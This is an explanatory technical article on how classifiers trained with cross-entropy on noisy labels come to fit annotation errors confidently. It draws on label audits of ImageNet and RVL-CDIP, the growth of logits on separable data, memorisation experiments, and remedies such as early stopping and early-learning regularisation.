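# How training on noisy labels leads models to fit errors confidently, and what robust losses can do about it

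## Noisy labels, the training loss and the meaning of over-optimisation

Label noise is the difference between the labels in a dataset and the correct labels. Most classifiers learn from examples that a person or a program has already labelled, such as photographs labelled with the name of the object, scanned pages with the type of document, or film reviews with a verdict. People who label thousands of items make mistakes because they get tired or lack the expertise, and programs that take labels from nearby web text make cruder ones. A model trained on these labels has no other source for the correct answers, so if training goes on long enough, it fits the wrong labels too, often with near-total confidence.

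An example's given label is the one recorded for it, and its true label is the correct one. The noise rate is the fraction of examples whose given and true labels differ.

### How a classifier learns from labels

Take a small classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fish. Its input is a photograph, as a list of pixel values. A neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, turns that input into three raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits. Suppose that for one photograph they come out as 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fish. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

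pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here that gives 66.5% for cat, 24.5% for dog and 9.0% for fish.

Training requires a single number that measures how bad this answer is. The standard choice is cross-entropy, also called log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the given label. The loss is 0.41 if the given label is cat and 2.41 if it is fish. The training loss is the average of these losses over the training set, the examples the model learns from.

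Training adjusts the model in gradient steps. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and a step moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, as *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes. For the photograph above, a step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would move them to about 2.33, 0.76 and −0.09, which raises the probability of cat from 66.5% to 77%. If the annotator had typed "fish" by mistake, the step would have raised the fish logit instead.

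Developers also test the model on a held-out set of examples, on which they take no gradient steps, to see how it does on new inputs.

Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. The class probabilities for the cat photograph are 51%, 31% and 19% at temperature 2, and 87%, 12% and 2% at temperature 0.5. The order of the classes never changes, so applying a temperature to a trained model changes the confidence of its predictions but not its accuracy.

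Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence gets 80 of them right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to fuller bins. This error was 16.5 percentage points for one deep image network of that era, and dividing its logits by a single temperature, fitted afterwards on held-out data, cut the error to 1.3.

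In principle, cross-entropy should produce calibrated models, because its expected value is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the given labels. When those labels are noisy, a model can match their frequencies perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities for the true labels.

### Kinds of wrong label

Under uniform noise, the simplest kind, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a picture of a cat keeps its label with probability 60% and gets each of the nine other labels with probability about 4.4%. Uniform noise is popular in experiments largely because researchers can easily add it to a clean dataset, but human annotators rarely make errors this way.

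Annotators confuse particular classes. In this class-dependent noise, the chance of each wrong label depends on the true class, so dogs are labelled as cats far more often than as fish. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) gives an unusually well-documented case. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories, and is the standard benchmark for document classification. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the auditors relabelled, 83.9% were memos. The confusion ran mostly one way. Of the pages labelled "letter", 15.5% belonged in another category, compared with 1.7% of those labelled "memo".

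Noise is input-dependent when the chance of an error varies with the example itself, even within one class. For instance, annotators are more likely to mislabel a confusing photograph of a snake than a clear one of the same species. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, describe such a case from ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. A picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that a non-expert can barely distinguish from the viper. The annotators identified it only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

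Wrong labels would be common among the images that classifiers miss even if labelling errors were random, because a classifier that correctly identifies an easy image is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and examined the 1,892 that all of them missed. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. This difference does not by itself show that label noise is input-dependent, with harder images more likely to be mislabelled.

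Volkov and colleagues' results allow a fairer test, which scores models against corrected labels. On images that show a single ImageNet class, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 named the corrected class 81% of the time when the old and new labels agreed, but only 46% when they differed. Some of that drop may come from remaining mistakes in the new labels. Such mistakes would also suggest that people find these images hard, so the label noise in ImageNet does seem to depend on the input.

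All of this assumes that each example has one true label, and plenty don't. One ImageNet photograph has the label "computer mouse", and it does show a mouse, along with a keyboard, a desk and a sweatshirt, which are all ImageNet classes too. The label isn't wrong, just one of several right answers. By Volkov and colleagues' count, 33.3% of the validation images have more than one correct label and 3.8% have none. Ambiguity calls for a different response from noise: a model that splits its probability between "mouse" and "keyboard" is doing well, whereas one that splits it between "viper" and "sidewinder" because annotators mixed them up has absorbed an error. (Language models face ambiguity all the time, since a sentence usually has many acceptable next words.)

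Audits draw this line in different places. Larson and Leach call 10.5% of RVL-CDIP's labels erroneous, but only 3.84% of the pages have a wrong label with a single correct replacement. Another 5.17% fit none of the 16 categories, and 1.49% fit several.

### How common wrong labels are

Older estimates of label noise vary widely. Song and colleagues cited noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% for real-world datasets. A year later, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated an average of at least 3.3% errors across ten popular test sets, whose labels people had tended to assume were right. The estimates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (doodles). These figures are now out of date, and the 2021 estimate was much too low for ImageNet at least.

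The reason is that Northcutt and colleagues asked crowd workers only about images that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious, so their count excluded any error the algorithm missed. Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to re-examine all 50,000 validation images, and called the result ReImageNet. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports a lower error rate than theirs for a subset of the ReImageNet records. Guo computed error rates from both ReImageNet and ReaL, an earlier relabelling from 2020.

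| Count of wrong ImageNet validation labels | Basis | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Crowd workers' review of 5,440 flagged images | at least 5.8% |
| *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* | 30,908 ReImageNet records | 8.1% |
| Guo, from ReImageNet | All images except the 2% with an unsure annotation | 11.1% |
| Volkov and colleagues | All 50,000 images | about 12% |
| Guo, from ReaL | Raters' verdicts on classes that models proposed | 15.7% |

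ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The 14% on which they disagree is more than the share of original labels that ReImageNet marks as wrong. The evidence therefore supports little more than a rough estimate of ImageNet's noise rate, somewhere above 10%.

Simpler tasks have far cleaner labels. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, Guo found that the most common vote among about 50 people differed from the official label on 0.8% of test images.

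Most of these audits cover test or validation data, and Volkov and colleagues say they make no claim about ImageNet's training set. The exception is the audit of RVL-CDIP, in which seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking every page, including the training pages. The error rate in the training split was about the same as in the whole dataset. Error rates differ widely between categories, with 31.3% of labels wrong in the letter category and 1.5% in the resume category. An earlier estimate of the overall rate by the same group, from a sample of 16,000 pages, was slightly lower, perhaps because some patterns of error only become visible to someone who reads a whole category.

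Benchmarks for language models also have noisy labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and M., 2026) points out that developers rarely revisit the labels after release, and that new benchmarks often reuse older ones along with their errors.

### Over-optimisation

The training loss measures how well a model agrees with the noisy labels it is given, but the goal is agreement with the true labels. At a noise rate of 10%, nine in ten of the given labels are correct, so early in training, better agreement with the given labels also means better agreement with the true ones. Over-optimisation means lowering the training loss past the point where performance on the true labels starts to fall.

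RVL-CDIP shows how much matching the given labels can differ from classifying documents correctly. The best reported model agrees with the labels on 98.8% of test pages. If roughly 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the model must reproduce about nine in ten of the wrong ones, even if all its disagreements fall on them. Some of those pages have no right answer, so not every match is an avoidable mistake, but skill at recognising documents can't alone explain such a high score. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, and that the labelling errors follow the same patterns in both sets. A model can therefore match a wrong label by recalling a near-copy or by learning the filing clerks' labelling habits.

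Northcutt and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2021. On mislabelled test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, larger networks predicted the original, wrong label more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected label less often. Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on the full test sets, so the harm was small at those noise rates.

Over-optimisation can happen without any wrong labels, because a training set is a finite sample and a model can fit chance patterns in it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats this as a gap between the intended objective and the one used in training. More data narrows that gap, but it doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels if the new labels are equally noisy. With unlimited examples and the 40% uniform noise described above, the model with the lowest expected cross-entropy would give "cat" a probability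 of 60% for an image that clearly shows a cat. It would still pick "cat", but if more than half of all memos were labelled "letter", the model with the lowest expected cross-entropy would classify a typical memo as a letter.

Whether a model is over-optimised also depends on the performance measure. In one of the 2017 calibration experiments, an image network's held-out cross-entropy, which measures the quality of its predicted probabilities, got worse late in training while its held-out error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

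The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, a term from economics: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Maier and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which optimising the measure further makes the real goal worse. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this form in models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation, where the true objective began to fall after enough optimisation of its proxy.

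The usual safeguard is to stop training when the score on a held-out set starts to fall. Whether this works depends on the kind of noise. If 40% of the held-out labels are wrong and the errors are uniform, a perfect model scores only 60%, but better models still score higher on average, so the developer can see when the model gets worse. If the held-out labels repeat the class-dependent errors of the training set, a model that has learned to label memos as "letter" scores higher for doing so, and the developer sees no reason to stop.

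## Why minimising cross-entropy ends in confident fits of wrong labels

A model trained with cross-entropy on noisy labels learns the frequencies of those labels if it has unlimited data, which leaves it less confident than it should be. If the training set is finite and the model has enough parameters, it can instead fit every wrong label individually and become far too confident.

### The best prediction with unlimited data

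Take again the ten classes with 40% uniform noise, and suppose that every photograph clearly shows its class. The model trains on an endless supply of new cat photographs and gives class k the probability pₖ. If qₖ is the frequency of the given label k, the expected cross-entropy is

L(p) = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

To find the best p, compare it with a model that predicts exactly q:

L(p) − L(q) = −Σₖ qₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

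Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the right-hand side is at least −Σₖ qₖ(pₖ/qₖ − 1), which is −Σₖ pₖ + Σₖ qₖ = 0. So q is the only prediction that minimises the loss. The model does best by putting 0.6 on "cat" and 0.044 on each other class, which gives a loss of about 1.55 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). All of that loss comes from the annotators' randomness. At a noise rate of 10%, the lowest possible loss would be 0.54 nats.

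The model's top choice is still right. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove this more generally. Let g be the true class probabilities for an input, K the number of classes and ω the noise rate at that input, with wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes. The noisy frequencies are then

q = (1 − ωK/(K−1)) · g + ω/(K−1)

The noise shrinks the true probabilities towards a uniform distribution. The classes keep their order as long as ω is below (K−1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes, even if some inputs are noisier than others. This result depends on the noise being spread evenly across the classes. When annotators mostly confuse one class with another, as with the memos filed as letters, the most probable class can change.

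The noise leaves the top choice unchanged but makes the probabilities wrong. The model in the example gives its top choice a probability of 60% and is right every time, so it is underconfident by 40 percentage points. Olmin and Lindsten prove that predictions which match the noisy frequencies are never calibrated to the true labels under this kind of noise. They also trained a small network on a two-class toy problem, stopping early to avoid overfitting. With 20% of the labels flipped, it reached 98.4% accuracy on clean test data, against 99.2% without noise, but its predictions were visibly less certain. This would hardly matter to someone who only needs the predicted class, but a hospital that sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a doctor would send far too many.

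### What a finite training set changes

A real training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label. The average cross-entropy over that set is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(given label of example i)

The cross-entropy loss on an example is zero only if the model gives that example's label a probability of one. So the training loss can approach zero only if the model becomes certain of every given label, including the wrong ones.

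How closely a model can fit wrong labels depends on how well it can tell the photographs apart. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 cat photographs have wrong labels. A model that makes the same prediction for every cat can't get its training loss on them much below 1.55 nats. A large network can, because each photograph has its own background, lighting and pixel noise, so the network can learn to predict "cat" in general but "fish" for one particular picture. Even a large network can't fit conflicting labels on exact duplicates. If the same page is labelled "memo" once and "letter" once, the average loss on the two copies is at least 0.69 nats.

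In this example, a training loss well below 1.55 nats means the model has learned about individual labels. That information is useless for new photographs, because the annotators' errors on them are independent of their errors on the training set. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how much information a small network's predictions contain about the given labels beyond what the true class provides. This quantity rose on the training set as the network memorised more labels, but stayed near zero on held-out images with freshly drawn noisy labels.

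Now suppose that, in the best case, the fully fitted model gives the true class of every new photograph a probability of 99.9% and splits the remaining 0.1% evenly over the other nine classes. If the new labels are as noisy as the old ones, 40% of them are wrong, and the loss on each of those is −ln(0.001/9), or 9.1 nats. The average loss is 3.64 nats, which is worse than that of a model that gives every class 10%.

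| Prediction for a new cat photograph | Mean loss on new noisy labels (nats) | Loss on the true label (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every class | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 60% on cat, 4.4% on each other class | 1.55 | 0.51 |
| 99.9% on cat | 3.64 | 0.001 |
| 99.9% on one wrong class | 8.70 | 9.10 |

When a photograph shows a cat, a prediction of 99.9% "cat" has almost no loss on the true label, so a rising loss on noisy held-out labels does not prove that the model has become worse at recognising cats. The main danger is confidence in a wrong class. A model that always gives its top choice 99.9% has a higher loss on the true labels than a model that gives the same choices 60%, once those choices are wrong on more than about 8% of new photographs.

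### How one wrong label outweighs twenty right ones

So far this only shows where the minimum of the training loss lies. The gradient shows how training gets there. In terms of the logits z, the loss on an example with given label y is

ℓ = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiate this with respect to zₖ. The second term gives exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just the softmax probability pₖ. The first term gives −1 if k is the given label and 0 otherwise. Therefore

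∂ℓ/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. A gradient step moves in the opposite direction, so it raises the given label's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each other logit in proportion to that class's probability.

For the earlier photograph, the model assigns 66.5% to cat and 9% to fish. If the annotator typed "fish" by mistake, a step of size 1 raises the fish logit by 0.91 and lowers the cat logit by 0.67, which increases the probability of fish from 9% to 30%. With cross-entropy, the lower the probability the model assigns to a label, the larger the update towards that label, whether the probability is low because the model has more to learn or because the annotator made a mistake.

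Wrong labels gain influence relative to correct ones as training goes on. Once the model gives a correct label a probability of 95%, that example pushes the label's logit up with a gradient of magnitude only 0.05. For a wrong label given 2%, the magnitude is 0.98, about as much as twenty such correct examples combined. At a noise rate of 5%, there are only 19 correct labels for each wrong one. If the model gives the correct labels 99%, it takes about a hundred of them to match one wrong label.

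In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find the same asymmetry by treating cross-entropy as reinforcement learning, in which a model samples an answer and receives a reward. For a language model that predicts the next token, cross-entropy is equivalent to a reward of 1/p when the sampled token matches the text, where p is the model's probability for that token, and zero otherwise. A match at 2% gets a reward of 50, compared with 1.05 at 95%. Tokens that don't match get no explicit penalty, and their probabilities fall only because the softmax makes all the probabilities add up to one. With a constant reward of 1, the force of the label at 2% would drop from 0.98 to about 0.02, which is roughly how some robust losses work.

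In the ten-class example, the correct labels at first outweigh the wrong ones because they are the majority. Averaged over all the cats, the push on the cat logit is q − p, where q is the frequency of the label "cat" and p is its predicted probability. In an untrained model that gives every class 10%, this is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in favour of "cat". The push shrinks as the model learns and reaches zero when p is 60%, which is the best prediction for unlimited data. At that point, each correctly labelled photograph pushes the cat logit up by 0.4, each mislabelled one pushes it down by 0.6, and the two groups cancel out.

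The gradients from correctly and wrongly labelled cat photographs cancel out only in the features that all cats share. If one cat photograph mislabelled "fish" has an unusual pattern in its background, no other photograph counteracts the effect of that pattern, so the model can lower its loss by linking the pattern to "fish". Further training mostly fits such features, which are specific to individual photographs.

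Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, prove a version of this for a linear classifier, which is far simpler than a neural network. The classifier has to separate two overlapping clouds of points in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples, and a single direction in that space distinguishes the true classes. At first every example has a similar weight in the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority determines the gradient's direction, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true classes even of mislabelled examples. Meanwhile the weights of the correctly labelled examples shrink and those of the mislabelled ones grow. The gradient then turns towards directions unrelated to the true classes, and there are enough of these for the classifier to memorise every wrong label eventually.

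For a deep network, the gradient with respect to the parameters is the same difference p − y, multiplied by a matrix that describes how strongly each parameter affects each logit. The label affects the gradient only through that difference, so Liu and colleagues argue that label noise acts the same way as in the linear case. Their proof covers only the linear case, but they observed the same sequence in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) gives the same explanation for deep networks: the gradients of clean examples dominate at first, and those of mislabelled examples gradually take over.

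### Why the logits keep growing

A model has fitted its training set once the given label has the highest logit on every example. Data that a linear model can fit in this way are called linearly separable. The loss is still above zero after the model has fitted the data, and doubling all the logits lowers it on every example, because this doubles the gaps between the given label's logit and the other labels' logits. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

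Doubling the logits has the same effect as halving the softmax temperature, so the model's predictions sharpen as training scales up its logits. In the ten-class example, where one label has a probability of 60% and each of the others 4.4%, unlimited noisy data would make the expected loss lowest at a logit gap of 2.6. On a finite, separable training set, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even past 9.1, where the predicted probability reaches 99.9%.

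Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed gradient descent in this situation in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If a set of weights classifies the whole training set correctly, moving the model in the direction of those weights widens the gap on every example, so the loss always slopes downwards in that direction. The gradient therefore can't be zero at any finite point, and the weights have to keep growing.

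They grow slowly, though. When the gap m on an example is large, its loss and gradient are both about e^(−m). If the gap grows at that rate, it increases as the logarithm of training time, so widening it by one unit requires training about 2.7 times as long in total. Soudry and colleagues prove that for linear models the weights approach a fixed direction multiplied by ln t, where t is the number of steps, while the training loss falls roughly as 1/t. The result also holds for cross-entropy with more than two classes, for almost all separable datasets.

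The fixed direction is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the closest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, emphasises that the scale of the weights grows without limit while their direction converges. Late in training, the optimiser mostly increases the scale, and the direction changes slowly.

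By then, only the examples with the smallest gaps still affect the direction, because the gradient of every other example is exponentially smaller. A mislabelled photograph lies among photographs with a different label, so its gap is probably among the smallest. If so, errors have a disproportionately large influence on the final boundary.

The proof applies to linear models and a few restricted cases of deep networks, such as training one layer while the others stay fixed. But Soudry and colleagues found the same pattern in a full image classification network trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

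| Epoch | Size of the weights | Training loss | Training error | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The labels in CIFAR-10 are nearly clean, so this growth does not require label noise. When some labels are wrong, the same process makes the model nearly certain of those too.

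### How accuracy can hold while log loss gets worse

In that experiment the held-out loss more than doubled while the held-out error fell. This follows from the growth in scale, because accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, while log loss also depends on how far it exceeds the others.

Suppose a two-class classifier has a logit gap of 2 on every example. It is right on the whole training set and on 90% of new examples. We multiply its logits by 2, and then by 4.

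| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | Accuracy on new examples | Training loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 90% | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 90% | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 90% | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The loss on the examples the model gets right is already small and has little room to fall, while the loss on the 10% it gets wrong grows in proportion to the gap. Soudry and colleagues show that a linear model's held-out loss eventually grows at least as fast as ln t if the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one held-out example.

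*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) makes this split precise by dividing the log loss into calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the model's probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. In the example above, the best remapping is to predict 90% every time, which gives a refinement error of 0.325 in all three rows. The calibration error rises from 0.002 to 0.093 and then to 0.475.

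Berta and colleagues found that the two errors usually reach their lowest points at different times in training, so the epoch with the lowest held-out loss is a compromise that is best for neither. Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the epoch whose held-out loss is lowest after fitting a temperature, and then keeping that temperature. On three image datasets, this gave a lower final loss than the usual procedure. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, though results on small or easy ones were less clear. Soudry and colleagues had advised watching the held-out error rate instead of the loss, which avoids stopping just because the logits have grown. But Berta and colleagues found that on tabular data this often led to a poor log loss, even with a fitted temperature.

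Neither rule solves the problem of noisy held-out labels. A temperature fitted to those labels calibrates the model to the noisy frequencies. In the ten-class example, that would lower the probability of the true class from 99.9% back to 60%. Temperature scaling also can't restore a top choice that memorisation has already changed.

Guo and colleagues' 2017 calibration experiments made the split widely known. Their explanation was that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. Deeper and wider networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, and so were networks with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. They claimed to have shown only that capacity and weak regularisation went together with miscalibration, not that they caused it.

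*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks from 2017. High accuracy therefore doesn't have to come with overconfidence. Within families, however, larger models still tended to be slightly worse calibrated. In one family, longer training made models more accurate but worse calibrated, which fits the account of growing logits.

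In one comparison, a family of models pretrained on billions of social media images, with users' hashtags as noisy labels, was worse calibrated at a given accuracy than similar networks trained on ordinary labels. This is weak evidence that noisy labels worsen calibration, because the families also differ in other ways, and models pretrained without any labels were also worse calibrated at a given accuracy.

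Accuracy held up in the CIFAR-10 experiment because the labels were good, and it is less likely to do so when many labels are wrong. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model with more dimensions than training examples, trained on labels that are partly random even given the input. If gradient descent runs indefinitely, the log loss on new data goes to infinity and the calibration error never falls below a fixed positive level. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, the error rate on new data also rose once the model began to fit every label.

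Rescaling the weights can't fix that, because their direction is wrong. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues prove that any linear model that fits every training label has an excess error (its error rate minus the best classifier's) of at least a constant divided by √(ln n), where n is the number of examples. To halve this bound, someone with a thousand examples would need a trillion. Other researchers have found high-dimensional settings in which the maximum-margin separator predicts well despite noisy labels, which is called benign overfitting. Their results are compatible with Wu and colleagues' bound, which doesn't apply to every problem.

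### What the failure depends on

Minimising cross-entropy leads to confident fits of wrong labels only when the training set is finite, the model is flexible enough to fit individual labels, and training makes enough passes over the data for the model to do so.

The number of passes matters because each example in a first pass is new to the model, so its gradient is, on average, the one that unlimited data would give. Only on later passes does the model meet the same wrong label again, and only then can it lower its loss by having memorised it. (Large language models see much of their pretraining text just once.)

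Wu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, there is always a point at which to stop training so that the model's probabilities approach the correct ones as the dataset grows, even with more dimensions than examples. These are the probabilities that annotators assign each label, so the underconfidence caused by noise remains. The proof also chooses the stopping point using the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so it doesn't show how to find that point.

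Penalising large weights has a similar effect to stopping training early. For a broad class of losses that includes this one, Wu and colleagues show that each stopping time has a matching penalty strength. The two sets of weights differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and in size by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. Both methods keep the weights finite, which also keeps the model's confidence finite.

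Changing only the loss may not stop a network from fitting wrong labels. Olmin and Lindsten trained a network on handwritten digits with up to half of the labels corrupted. With cross-entropy, it fitted nearly all the given labels within 500 epochs, and its accuracy on clean test images fell. With mean absolute error, which limits how much any one example can contribute to the loss, test accuracy stayed high. But when they started training with mean absolute error from the weights that cross-entropy had produced, the network stayed overfitted and reached a lower training loss than it had from a random start. A solution that fits the wrong labels therefore existed under mean absolute error too, but training from a random start had not reached it.

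## What memorised errors do to predictions on new data

A network can fit every wrong label in its training set and still classify most new photographs correctly. The damage from these errors depends on the noise rate, when training stops, and the size of the model relative to its training set.

### Fitting labels with no pattern in them

In the best-known experiment on memorisation, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet a random label (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). They then trained ordinary image networks on these randomly labelled images, with the same settings as for the original labels.

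| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Original | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Original | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.2% | 0.1% |

The networks trained on random labels fitted all 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 and 95% of the nearly 1.3 million in a larger dataset, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing. Training took only slightly longer than with the original labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

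This ruled out one popular explanation of why large networks do well on new data, that they can in effect represent only simple functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, the training error of such networks would have stayed high on random labels. The usual methods of restraining a network also didn't reliably prevent it from fitting random labels. With both weight decay and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. Weight decay did stop an older network, AlexNet, from fitting random CIFAR-10 labels.

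Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input values each. That is about 102,000 weights for their cropped CIFAR-10 images, far fewer than the 1.6 million in the small Inception network. The proof establishes only that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training found them in the experiments.

### Shared patterns usually come first

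In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) showed that networks fit correct labels more easily than random ones, which would not happen if they simply memorised everything. They trained a network on handwritten digits 100 times from different starting points, for one epoch each time. With the real data, the network got many of the same digits right every time and many others wrong every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Real datasets evidently contain easy examples, which fit patterns that the network learns almost at once.

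With between 20% and 80% of the labels randomised, accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The period before the peak is the early-learning phase, in which a network gets better at predicting true labels, even for many of the examples whose given labels are wrong.

Liu and colleagues proved that early learning happens even in a linear classifier. They showed that accuracy on the mislabelled examples rises during this phase, but didn't establish by how much. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives a similar two-stage process for a nonlinear network.

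Early learning, in which networks fit correct labels before wrong ones, seems to be a strong tendency of ordinary training, but it has exceptions. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly before the correct ones, and Liu and Lu saw the same order on handwritten digits. They attribute this to computing each gradient step from the whole training set, which can make each wrong label exert a stronger pull than each correct one. Another possible reason, which would apply to modular addition but not to the digits, is that the task has no easy pattern. Networks often discover the rule of modular addition only long after memorising the training set, a delay known as grokking, so at first they have to memorise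 the correct answers too.

### Early stopping and early-learning regularisation

The simplest way to exploit early learning is to stop training before the network fits the errors. In one of Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs with the original labels, test accuracy peaked at 72.6% but fell to 67.2% by the end of training. They saw no such gain from stopping early on CIFAR-10, whose labels are much cleaner. The 72.6% is slightly optimistic because they used the test set to choose the stopping point.

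No single stopping point suits every input. *Forget Me Not* (2025) tracks test images that a network classifies correctly at some point in training and then gets wrong. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes, this forgetting was much more common when the network was trained on only a tenth of the data. Stopping early would keep some of those images correctly classified, but the network would get others wrong that it would have learned later.

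Liu and colleagues proposed a way to keep training without losing what the network learned early on. Their early-learning regularisation keeps a running average t of the model's past predictions for each training example, and adds a term to the cross-entropy:

L = cross-entropy + (λ/n) Σᵢ ln(1 − Σₖ pᵢₖ tᵢₖ)

The added term falls steeply as the current prediction p and the average t concentrate on the same class. Suppose a model gives a cat photograph 95% for cat, 3% for dog and 2% for fish, its running average is the same, and the given label is "fish". Under plain cross-entropy, a step of size 1 on the logits lowers the cat logit by 0.95 and raises the fish logit by 0.98. With λ = 3, the step raises the cat logit by 0.42 and the fish logit by 0.43, so the fish logit gains almost nothing relative to the cat logit. If the given label is "cat", the upward push on the cat logit grows from 0.05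 to 1.42, so correctly labelled examples keep their influence late in training.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| Clothing1M, about 38.5% real errors | 69.1% | 72.9% |

The gain was much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million product photographs labelled from the surrounding text on shopping websites. It is probably harder to keep a network from fitting real errors than artificial ones because real errors follow patterns, which a network learns early. The method has no access to the true labels, so it preserves the model's early predictions even when they are wrong. If more than half of all memos are labelled "letter", the model will already predict "letter" for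 memos early in training.

### Fitted noise returns at a similar rate

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested what happens when nothing stops a network from fitting wrong labels. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images into two classes, animals and objects, and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, so only 3% of all the training labels were wrong. Then they trained a large network until it fitted every label.

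The network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, although its training labels had never identified cats. It also reproduced more complicated noise. When half of each class's labels were kept and 20% and 30% were moved to two other classes, the network's confusions on new images closely matched those in its training labels.

With unlimited data, noise lowers the model's probabilities but leaves its top choice correct. The best possible classifier would call every cat an animal, because 70% of the cats have that label. The fully fitted network instead behaves more as if it drew a label at random from the training frequencies each time it saw a cat.

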